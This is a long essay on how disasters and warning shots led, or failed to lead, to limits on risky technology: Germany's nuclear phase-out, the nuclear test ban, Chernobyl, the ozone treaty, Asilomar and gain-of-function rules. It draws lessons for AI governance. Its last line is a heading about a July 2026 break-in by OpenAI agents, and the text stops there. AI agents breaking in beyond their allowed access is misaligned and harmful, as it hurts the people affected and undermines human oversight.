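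*The Shelf Life of a Socio-Technical Disaster* (Hoffman and Durlak, 2016) compares official reports and politics in Germany, France and the United States after Fukushima. French and American officials treated the accident as a technical problem that better safety measures could solve. German officials did too at first, but renewable energy companies wanted the business that closed reactors would lose, protest groups persuaded people that a similar disaster could happen in Germany, and the ethics commission argued firmly for abandoning nuclear power. The commission is the least convincing of these causes, since Merkel appointed it after she had ordered the first shutdowns.

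Ownership may have made France more reluctant to close reactors. The French state owned about 85% of EDF, which ran all of the country's reactors, so closing them would have destroyed public assets. In Germany, much of the immediate loss fell on private shareholders, although the government agreed in 2021 to pay the companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. But Baden-Württemberg's new Green-led government supported closing the reactors even though the German state had bought a large stake in one of the country's four nuclear operators only months before the Fukushima accident.

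Earlier concern helped to create the conditions that several of these explanations describe, so they don't really compete with prior concern as an explanation. Opposition to nuclear power made the German Greens a national party, and the Greens helped to pass the subsidies that built up the renewables industry. By 2011, German concern was reflected in laws, companies and seats in parliament as well as in public opinion. Four countries are too few to determine reliably how much each factor contributed.

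Germany could also act alone, because closing reactors at home protects a country in a way that a national ban on AI would not, as one of lc's readers noted. It also did not need to fear that France would gain a decisive advantage by keeping its reactors running.

### The cost of acting on an old fear

Critics of the German decision argue that it made people less safe. Germany closed nuclear plants, which emit almost no carbon, while it was still burning large amounts of coal. When the government announced in 2019 that it would also give up coal, a Wall Street Journal editorial that Schneider quotes called this "the world's dumbest energy policy". Schneider adds that the transition made Germany more dependent on Russian gas, a dependence that Russia tried to exploit after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

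The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated how much electricity other power plants would have produced if the reactors had stayed open, and concluded that coal and imports had replaced much of the lost supply. They estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, and that the costs of closing the reactors far exceeded the likely savings from avoiding nuclear accidents and waste. In Japan, another group of economists found that shutting down reactors raised electricity prices, which led people to heat their homes less in cold weather. The resulting deaths probably outnumbered those from the Fukushima accident.

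Defenders of the phase-out reply that Germany's carbon emissions kept falling because wind and solar power grew quickly, but emissions could have fallen faster if the reactors had stayed open and coal plants had closed first. A better reply is that renewable energy might have grown more slowly without the phase-out, because it would have had less political support and more competition. The estimate of 1,100 deaths does not include this effect, and nobody can say with much confidence how large it was.

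Another reply is that a risk assessment should include more than expected deaths. Merkel's ethics commission argued that decades of conflict over nuclear power had poisoned the social climate in Germany, which was a harm in itself. Some supporters of the phase-out also agree with the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that accidents are unavoidable in systems as complex as reactors. Expected deaths may be a poor measure of the risk of an accident that could force the evacuation of a large city. Tokyo avoided evacuation in 2011 partly because of the wind direction.

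These replies justify caution about nuclear power better than they justify Germany's choice to phase out nuclear power before coal. Germans learned rather little about their own reactors from the accident, since those reactors faced almost no danger from tsunamis. Yet in the poll taken three days after the earthquake, 70% thought a similar catastrophe could happen in Germany. People had feared nuclear power for decades, and the policy that was ready in 2011 addressed that fear. Germany did not set a legal date for ending coal power until 2020.

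## International limits after nuclear tests, Chernobyl and the ozone hole

Germany could close its reactors whether or not France did the same. Countries competing over weapons are less free to stop alone, and the closest precedent for slowing such a race is the attempt by the United States and the Soviet Union to limit nuclear tests. Both countries stopped testing for nearly three years from late 1958, started again in 1961, and agreed in 1963 to test only underground. They relied on tests to develop new bomb designs, so a lasting ban on all tests would have nearly halted that work.

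### Castle Bravo and the fear of fallout

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, put its yield at 15 megatons, nearly twice what the testers had expected and about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive fallout made some 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life. Fallout also fell on the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat about 85 miles away. The crew fell ill, and one man died.

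The news caused alarm around the world, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. President Eisenhower was tempted, and in May he told his advisers that a moratorium might improve America's image, since everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, strongly opposed the idea, and he was reluctant to overrule it.

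Most Americans sided with the commission. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989) reviewed 61 polls on testing and found that 71% of the public supported going ahead with hydrogen bomb tests in April 1954, weeks after the accident. In polls from 1955 and early 1956, support for testing was at least 80%.

Concern grew later, as campaigners and scientists explained what fallout could do. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests but lost the election. The following year peace activists founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), and scientists such as Linus Pauling warned of leukaemia and genetic damage. In 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bones, turned up in American wheat and milk. Graham found that the share of people with fairly detailed knowledge of fallout rose from 17% in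 1955 to 56% in 1961, the largest such increase on any nuclear issue. But when pollsters asked people to name the most important problem or election issue in their own words, only 1% to 5% mentioned testing.

Answers also depended on whether the Soviet Union would stop testing, and most Americans supported stopping only if it did. The Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers' *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban* reprints two Gallup questions. In April 1957, 64% thought the United States should stop testing if all other countries did, including Russia. A year later, Gallup asked whether the United States should stop, without mentioning other countries, and only 28% agreed. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik between the two polls, but the wording more likely explains the difference, because Graham found the same split throughout the period.

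### A moratorium without a treaty

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its nuclear tests, which pressured Eisenhower to respond. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that the United States would become morally isolated and lose allies such as Japan and Britain if it kept testing. A panel of scientists told Eisenhower that the United States would be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly every class of weapon by the end of the year, so a ban would preserve an American lead. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect even small explosions in the atmosphere and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

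The day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries then hurried to complete their planned tests. Fedchenko, in *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, counts 116 explosions in 1958, more than twice as many as in 1957. He lists none in 1959 and three in 1960, all French.

Under the moratorium, both countries stopped testing for almost three years with no treaty and no inspectors. They went on building weapons they had already tested, so the arms race continued. Still, the moratorium shows that two frightened and hostile countries could each forgo tests that their own generals wanted.

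They failed to make the arrangement permanent, mainly because they could not agree on how to check for underground tests. In late 1958 American tests in Nevada seemed to show that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. The Air Force had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, but it kept the work so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, considered the inspectors spies and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was.

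By spring 1960 the negotiators had nevertheless narrowed their differences, and the leaders were due to meet in Paris in May. Two weeks before the meeting, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance of an agreement disappeared. In 1961 the two countries clashed over West Berlin. Khrushchev, whose military wanted to test, ended the moratorium on September 1. President Kennedy ordered underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests the next spring. Fedchenko counts 178 explosions in 1962, more than in any other year.

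American opinion had also changed. Boyer (1984) reports in *From Activism to Apathy* that in late 1959, 77% of the public wanted the moratorium to continue. By the middle of 1961 most people supported new American tests, even before the Soviet Union had resumed its own, and 89% approved once Kennedy had resumed testing. Over the same period, the share of Americans who expected a world war within five years rose from 19% in August 1959 to 53% in September 1961, according to Smith (2003), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*. Since support for testing grew along with fear of war, Americans seem to have feared the Soviet Union more than the bombs themselves.

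### From the Cuban missile crisis to the treaty

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy blockaded the island, and for several days the two countries were close to nuclear war, until Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Ten months later the two countries signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. Polls suggest that this apparent warning shot did not work by frightening the public. The share of Americans who named foreign affairs as the country's most important problem rose from 35% in August to 72% in November. Yet by April 1963 only 24% expected a world war within five years, one of the lowest figures of the 1950s and 1960s. Many people saw the outcome as an American victory. In a survey of two Illinois towns during and just after the crisis, 45% thought it had made war less likely and 28% thought more likely.

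Leaders had been much closer than the public to the danger of the Cuban missile crisis. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later recalled thinking that he might never see another Saturday night. If the crisis helped produce the 1963 test ban treaty, it probably did so by making leaders more worried.

Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-chairman of SANE, also helped as an unofficial envoy. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, he visited Khrushchev in December 1962 on behalf of the Pope and brought a message from Kennedy, who wanted a test ban. Khrushchev then persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three inspections a year, because he believed that Kennedy would settle for that. When Kennedy asked for more, Khrushchev felt betrayed. Cousins went back in April 1963 to explain that it had been an honest misunderstanding. He also urged Kennedy to make a speech proposing a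 new approach to the Soviet Union, and wrote a draft. Kennedy gave the speech on June 10 and announced in it that the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt.

The dispute over inspections never ended, but negotiators in Moscow set it aside and took up a more limited ban. The United States had proposed this ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had rejected it until that spring. It covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations without sending inspectors. The three governments signed the treaty on August 5, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19. Kingdon's account fits this case well, because the policy had been available for four years when the politics became favourable.

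### Testing moves underground

The treaty almost immediately ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere. Underground, the two countries carried on, as Fedchenko's counts show.

| Year | American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere or under water | American and Soviet tests underground |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 43 | 5 |
| 1958 | 96 | 15 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 58 | 11 |
| 1962 | 117 | 58 |
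| 1963 | 4 | 43 |
| 1964 | 0 | 54 |
| 1965 | 0 | 52 |
| 1966 | 0 | 66 |
| 1967 | 0 | 59 |
| 1968 | 0 | 73 |

Boyer points out that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. American tests rose from 183 in 1958–62 to 229 in 1964–68, although the earlier period includes most of the moratorium. Soviet tests fell from 172 to 75 over the same periods. The treaty may therefore have slowed Soviet testing, since the Soviet Union had exploded only two bombs underground before 1963 and underground tests cost more.

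Neither government intended to stop developing weapons. NZPA-Reuter's *Senate Begins Debate* reported in September 1963 that Kennedy had agreed to reassure Congress that the treaty would not halt American atomic development. Opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff could have defeated the treaty in the Senate, but they supported it after the White House accepted their conditions on further testing. An essay in The New York Review of Books later described the result as a bonanza for the military, which learned to do underground almost everything that scientists had thought possible only in the atmosphere, including work on missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target.

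The treaty did more for public health. A government study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. France and China refused to sign and carried out 69 more atmospheric tests by 1980, but most of the fallout had come from the United States and the Soviet Union, which both signed.

Countries did not agree on a ban on all nuclear tests until after the Cold War. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, they began to sign one in 1996, but it has not come into force because nine states that must ratify it have not done so. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon this century.

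### Public pressure and leaders' motives

Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, thinks the public concern that SANE and similar groups helped create was a key factor behind the moratorium, and he gives Cousins much of the credit for the treaty. Cousins clearly mattered, but in 1963 he contributed through his access to two leaders rather than through mass pressure. He probably would not have had that access if he had not led a movement.

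Graham agrees that public opinion mattered but thinks most historians have misunderstood how. He argues that fear of fallout played a limited role, and that steady support for a mutual ban did more to help Eisenhower overrule his military and atomic energy advisers. He also blames campaigners for the treaty's limits. In his view, their demand for a moratorium, which was less popular, hid the strong support for a mutual agreement, and Kennedy learned of that support only after he had decided to negotiate a limited ban. This last argument is hard to accept in full, because disagreement over inspections blocked a complete ban, and American voters could not have made Khrushchev accept them.

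The government documents that Burr and Montford collected show other motives. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and above all he wanted to prevent China from getting them. His envoy to Moscow sounded Khrushchev out about joint action against the Chinese programme, without success. Khrushchev feared a West German bomb and had quarrelled with China. Each leader expected the treaty to hinder other countries that he did not want to catch up. Dulles's fear of losing allies was also partly a response to public concern, but mostly to concern in Japan and Europe.

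These motives explain why both governments wanted some agreement in 1963, but they explain less well why it banned the tests that caused fallout and allowed underground ones. Part of the reason is that the banned tests were easier to detect, and public concern probably also mattered. Underground explosions frightened few people, so continuing them did little political harm to any government.

Comparing Castle Bravo with the Cuban missile crisis gives a rough way to distinguish between the four positions on prior concern. In 1954 few people knew about fallout, no test ban proposal was ready, and the accident led to no limits on testing. By 1962 there had been eight years of campaigning, four years of negotiation and a successful moratorium, and the missile crisis led to a treaty within a year. This favours the view that prior concern and preparation affect the response, but the evidence is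 weak because one event was an accident and the other was nearly a war. The Berlin crisis of 1961 also complicates the comparison, because concern about fallout was already widespread by then and the response was to resume testing.

The years after the partial test ban of 1963 give less reason to hope that a partial measure will lead to a complete one. Boyer reports that 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the most urgent national problem in 1959, but only 16% did so in 1965. The Student Peace Union, which had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, drew 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. Boyer's explanations include better relations with the Soviet Union and the fact that people could no longer see the tests. The treaty also gave many people the impression that governments were dealing with the problem. The physicist Bernard Feld called it an ecological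 blessing but "an arms-control disaster". The Option Space takes the more hopeful view that the test ban prepared the way for the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the first limits on American and Soviet missiles in 1972. Both judgements may be fair, since further agreements did follow, but the weapons also became more numerous and more accurate.

### Sputnik and the fear of falling behind

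The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. It harmed nobody, but Americans understood that a rocket powerful enough to put it into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to their cities. Within a year Congress had passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded science and language teaching, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. The government also created a civilian space agency and put more effort into missiles.

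Americans were also worried before Sputnik, but about the Soviet Union. Soviet hydrogen bombs and a long-range missile test had not alarmed them much, but Sputnik convinced them that their country was falling behind. For anyone who feared a rival more than the technology, the only practical response was to go faster. Fallout endangered both sides, which was a reason to slow down. If we know only that people were worried before an event, we therefore can't predict much about what they will demand afterwards. We also need to know what worried them.

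Sputnik's effects on arms control were more mixed. Eisenhower responded partly by giving scientists a larger role in the White House, and they then supplied much of the technical case for a test ban. The testing moratorium began about a year after the launch. So a country can compete hard with a rival and still agree to limit one part of the competition, perhaps most easily when its leaders believe they are ahead in that part, as Eisenhower's advisers did.

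### Two conventions after Chernobyl

Agreements outside the arms race faced fewer obstacles. On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government did not warn neighbouring countries. Two days later, workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, detected unusually high radiation. Soviet officials admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed them for an explanation.

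Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments had agreed two binding conventions. One requires countries to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how they can ask for and provide help. The Law of the Sea convention took nine years to negotiate, and even the unusually fast treaty banning landmines took 14 months. The Option Space attributes the speed after Chernobyl mostly to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations. The Soviet Union and its Western rivals already belonged to it, and the agency's staff included nuclear experts and people who could draft treaties. A new forum would have had to win the trust of both sides in the Cold War before it could start work.

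Public concern explains less of the response to Chernobyl. By 1986 Europeans had been arguing about nuclear power for a decade, including in 1979, when the accident at Three Mile Island led to no treaty. The IAEA only reviewed its voluntary safety standards afterward and began sending expert teams to plants whose governments invited them. The important differences in 1986 were that radiation had crossed borders and the Soviet government had kept quiet about it. Chernobyl also showed that international law included no duty to warn other countries, a specific gap that diplomats could fill easily.

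The conventions also required very little of governments. They did not oblige any country to close a reactor, cancel a new one or accept inspectors, and each government decided those matters itself. Chernobyl therefore shows how quickly rivals can agree to share information after a disaster when a trusted institution exists, but it is poor evidence that they would agree to stop an activity.

### The ozone treaty

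The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, and governments later tightened it into a near-total ban. The Option Space puts the fall in ozone-depleting substances at 98% compared with 1990.

The process took 13 years and began in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from radiation that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet observed any damage, but many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. Chemical companies then held off broader limits for years. Meanwhile, the UN Environment Programme kept governments talking, and in March 1985 they signed a framework convention that committed them to cooperate but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British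 scientists reported that a large hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring.

By then most of the conditions for a treaty were in place. According to The Option Space, the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable alternatives to CFCs, so it gained from the regulation it had once opposed. The science convinced Secretary of State George Shultz, who helped persuade the Reagan administration, which generally disliked regulation. Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN programme, negotiated the compromises. The treaty started with modest cuts that governments could strengthen later, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

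When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, a scientific expedition was still collecting the measurements that tied the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs. The governments acted on a plausible theory and an alarming observation, so clear proof of the cause may help an agreement without being essential to it.

Public concern mattered most at the beginning. Consumers and legislators acted against aerosols years before anyone knew about the ozone hole, which showed companies that more regulation might follow and gave them a reason to look for substitutes. Concern explains the timing of the treaty much less well, because it had existed for a decade without producing one. The hole made the problem urgent, and DuPont's change of position removed the treaty's strongest opponent. An AI company would find it harder to change sides. DuPont could sell a different chemical for the same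 refrigerators, but a company that stopped developing more capable AI would have no obvious substitute to sell.

### Five conditions for an agreement

From cases like these, The Option Space derives five conditions that make a warning shot more likely to lead to an international agreement:

1. An established institution has the expertise and standing to bring countries together.
2. The cause of the harm is clear.
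3. The harm crosses borders.
4. The main countries' political incentives are aligned.
5. A workable solution already exists.

The essay tests these partly against COVID-19. The World Health Organization already existed and the harm was global, but the virus's origin was disputed and relations between the United States and China were bad. Countries took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which they adopted in 2025 without the United States and with no direct means of enforcement. The essay does not assess the test ban this way, but the ban's history allows a comparison.

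| Condition | Test ban (1963) | Chernobyl conventions (1986) | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Pandemic agreement (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | None; governments negotiated directly | IAEA | UN Environment Programme | World Health Organization |
| Clear cause | Yes, for fallout | Yes | Probable | Disputed |
| Harm across borders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aligned incentives | From mid-1963 | Yes | Yes, once industry changed sides | Weak |
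| Solution available | Limited ban, proposed in 1959 | Yes | Substitutes for CFCs | Partly |
| What it stopped | Atmospheric tests by those who signed | Nothing | Nearly all use of the chemicals | Nothing |

The test ban suggests that an institution to bring countries together is less important when an agreement depends on only two or three of them. Kennedy and Khrushchev could write to each other or send messages through Norman Cousins. But they had no inspectorate that both trusted, so they could limit only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory. A halt to AI development would need a similar inspectorate, since much of the work happens inside data centres and companies keep it secret.

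Aligned incentives are the most important condition, but they are the least useful for prediction because analysts usually infer them from the fact that governments agreed. Birkland's readers similarly infer how powerful an event was from the reaction to it. In early 1963, Khrushchev was angry and the talks were stuck, and few observers could have known that the incentives would align by July.

Fukushima is another difficulty for the list. The IAEA already existed, the cause was clear and the accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, yet it led only to a non-binding action plan. Perhaps too little harm reached other countries, or perhaps the 1986 conventions had already filled the most obvious gap. The essay uses well-documented cases that people often cite in debates about AI, and calls its list of conditions a rough map, with some overlap between them. That description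 seems right, because the list is a sensible account of what helped in a few famous cases but nobody has tested it on a larger set.

Prior concern is not one of the five conditions, although according to the essay even dramatic harm from AI may have no effect unless the public is already prepared to see it as a warning. Prior concern may work by helping to meet the five conditions. Earlier worry about fallout led to the proposals that negotiators used in 1963, and earlier worry about aerosols encouraged the search for substitutes. In both cases the concern took years to produce anything useful, and it was specific enough to point to a remedy. In the essay's assessment, AI currently does badly on several conditions, because investigators would struggle to trace the cause of an accident and no international body combines technical expertise with the authority to bring rivals together.

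## Pauses in genetic engineering and virus research

Governments already knew about the hole in the ozone layer when they agreed to limit CFCs, but biologists paused some of their own genetic engineering experiments in 1974 before anything had gone wrong. By contrast, COVID-19 killed millions of people and may have started in a laboratory, yet more than five years passed before the US government stopped funding the virus experiments that critics most feared.

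### Gene splicing and Asilomar

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA at chosen points and join pieces from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to combine bacterial genes with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In June 1971 one of his students described the work at a workshop, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. He feared that bacteria common in the human gut might carry genes from a tumour virus. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes Pollack calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment.

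Few molecular biologists had worried about such risks before. Fredrickson, who ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the late 1970s, describes laboratories where people handled viruses on open tables and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. Concern then spread through the field in about three years, though no accident had prompted it.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, for example inside bacteria. The 11 signatories promised to put off these experiments too, and asked the NIH to develop safety guidelines. They admitted that they were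 judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Time's *Doomsday* found no similar case of scientists policing themselves since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. That can only be true of open research, because the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk.

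The pause was fairly easy to keep. Much of the field's leadership could fit into one conference centre, and Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who helped invent the technique, were among those who asked for the delay. The work depended on public grants, so anyone who ignored the appeal would have risked their reputation with the colleagues who reviewed their applications. Hardly any company had money at stake, since Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first major gene-splicing company, only in 1976. The scientists competed hard, but the pause applied to all of them, so nobody lost a lead by joining it. It also lasted only months and left them plenty of other experiments to do.

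Public alarm came afterwards. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) recalls fears of new plagues and irreversible damage to the environment. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up some research at Harvard and MIT for several months, and members of Congress introduced several bills, but none became law. The most important rules were the guidelines that the NIH issued in 1976 for research it funded, which banned some experiments and required stricter precautions for riskier ones. The NIH began to relax them within three years, and by the early 1980s they exempted most experiments. Tests had found little sign of the feared dangers, but by then universities and new companies that wanted to exploit the technique also had a commercial interest in looser rules. The guidelines still exist, although NIH (2026) has proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biological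 hazards.

Experts' concern was therefore enough to pause research without a disaster or public pressure. Most people had probably never heard of gene splicing in 1974. But the worried scientists were also the ones whose research had to stop.

### The bird flu dispute

In 2011 two teams with American government funding altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread between mammals. H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it. The experiments were gain-of-function research, a broad category that also includes much harmless work. The teams hoped to learn how a pandemic might begin. Critics feared that a terrorist could copy the methods or that an altered virus could escape.

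Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes the argument over whether to publish two papers. A government advisory board first recommended leaving out some details. It met again in early 2012 to consider new drafts. A foreign government thought one of them too dangerous to send by post or email. Senior NIH officials, whose agency had funded the research, argued for publication, and the board voted to release both papers in full.

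In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which they later extended to a year. Berg's group had stopped because its members doubted that their experiments were safe. The flu researchers mostly had no such doubts, and said they needed time to explain the benefits of the research and the precautions they took. They went back to work in 2013, after some governments had reviewed their rules.

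### Accidents in federal laboratories

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, thought the research should not have resumed so easily. In 2014 he co-wrote a paper that used records of laboratory infections to argue that the research could start a pandemic and that safer methods could provide the same information. Some virologists replied that he had misinterpreted the data. That July he helped bring about 20 people together in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to press for change.

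The Cambridge group's timing was lucky, because several safety lapses at government labs came to light that summer. In June staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of colleagues to anthrax. On July 1 someone found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storage room at the NIH, and soon afterwards the press reported that the CDC had accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus. Nobody fell ill. The Cambridge group called for an assessment of the research's risks and benefits. Hundreds of scientists signed its statement, and hundreds signed a rival statement expressing confidence in existing safety standards. In October the Obama administration paused new funding for gain-of-function research on flu and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

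None of the accidents had involved gain-of-function research. Scientific American attributed the pause to renewed lobbying by critics, some of whom wanted the work suspended and others only a review. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist who had taken part in the Cambridge meeting, called the pause "a knee-jerk reaction". The accidents drew attention, and people with an existing complaint determined what the response targeted, as Birkland found with aviation security after September 11.

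The pause covered too much and too little. Some virologists had to stop work on ordinary seasonal flu. Yet Britschgi (2025) points out in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the NIH kept funding coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Experts still disagree about whether that research counts as gain-of-function.

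In December 2017, the Trump administration lifted the pause and assigned a panel to review the riskiest proposals. Funding agencies decided which proposals to send it. According to Britschgi, the panel saw only a handful and let nearly all of them proceed unchanged. It could also be slow. One team applied in February 2022 to study mutations in a weakened form of the COVID-19 virus. The panel rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

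### Why COVID-19 did not quickly bring limits

The number of deaths doesn't determine how quickly a government acts. The 2014 accidents harmed nobody but led to a funding pause within four months. After COVID-19, on which Soares based his pessimism about warning shots, the federal government issued no new policy on this research until May 2024.

One reason is that nobody has established where the virus came from. Many experts accept that it could have escaped from the Wuhan institute, which is a few miles from the market linked to many of the first known cases. Others, including the virologist Felicia Goodrum, think the evidence favours spread from animals. A leak would be a reason to restrict virus research, but a natural outbreak could be a reason to do more of it. Many virologists warned that new limits would leave the country less prepared for the next pandemic.

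The dispute also became partisan. In early 2020, senior NIH officials took part in private discussions in which participants acknowledged that a leak was possible. The public learned of this through a lawsuit more than a year later, and by then many people suspected a cover-up. In late 2021 Senator Roger Marshall, a Republican, proposed restrictions in a press release that repeatedly mentioned "Communist China" and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the bird flu work. Florida's Republican government passed its own limits in 2023. That year, dozens of virologists warned that congressional hearings could encourage an "anti-science, fear-based movement". Scientists who might have accepted tighter rules in 2014 now had reason to see them as an attack on their profession.

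The parties still agreed on some things. In 2024 the Biden administration suspended the grants of EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that had passed NIH money to the Wuhan institute. That September, 14 of the 15 members of a Senate committee supported a bill to create an independent board that could block funding for risky research. The bill did not become law before that Congress ended.

The pandemic also took up the attention of the people who would have written new rules. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the New York Times that the government's advisory board had met to discuss reforms in January 2020. At first, the pandemic delayed this work, which was already under way.

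The May 2024 policy required outside review for more kinds of experiments but did not ban any. Lipsitch gave it an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller 2024). He liked its clarity but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

### The order of May 2025

That policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On May 5, President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), an order to replace it. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries with weak oversight, and suspended such funding in the United States until a new policy was ready. In it, Trump accused the Biden administration of recklessness "even after COVID-19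 revealed the risk".

The government has carried out the order slowly.

| Task | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend funding for dangerous research | None fixed | The NIH suspended about 40 projects in July 2025 |
| New policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA | August 3, 2025 | Missed; the NIH told researchers how to follow a new policy in November 2026 |
| New policy on dangerous research | September 2, 2025 | Issued July 20, 2026 |
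| Strategy for privately funded research | November 1, 2025 | In July 2026 the government was still planning to explore options |
| Instructions from agencies on the new policy | November 17, 2026 | The NIH's were still pending in mid-November |

Hardly anyone was pleased with the suspensions of July 2025. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them. ASM (2025), a society of microbiologists, wrote on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions would hold back treatments for infectious diseases. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who had called the order a "major step", complained that the list of suspended projects included almost no virus research. He accused NIH staff of protecting the most dangerous projects by not reporting them.

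Britschgi reports that officials also argued about how much the public should see and whether agencies could bypass the rules for national security reasons. The White House office in charge was writing the administration's AI policy at the same time, which may have distracted it.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) finally banned federal funding for the dangerous category. An independent body must review any project that might fall into it, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya called the ban the first explicit prohibition. According to the NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects the NIH had already flagged will stay paused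 until the review body and the agencies' instructions are in place. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to November 16, 2026, still told researchers to watch for the NIH's instructions.

The pandemic probably explains why both the Biden and second Trump administrations acted, and the change of government explains much of the difference between their policies. Trump's first administration had lifted the funding pause in 2017, so a Republican president was not enough to bring limits. COVID-19 then made a dispute among specialists a national political issue. It also helped make critics of the research prominent, including Jay Bhattacharya, who now runs the NIH, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. Both say this kind of research created the virus. Biden's policy suggests that the rules would have become somewhat tighter under either party,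 but it relied on review, and only the second Trump administration chose a ban.

Much of the order's content came from earlier concerns. It defines dangerous research by seven possible results, such as making a virus more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The list is nearly identical to one in rules that the government issued in 2012, during the bird flu dispute. Officials had therefore identified these dangers long before COVID-19, and the pandemic eventually gave politicians a reason to act on them.

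The government could impose the ban without Congress because it was paying for the research. The policy states that stopping all such work, including privately funded experiments, would take a new law. Restricting government-funded research would do little to halt AI development, because private companies pay for most of it.

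## The OpenAI agents' break-in of July 2026 and the political response

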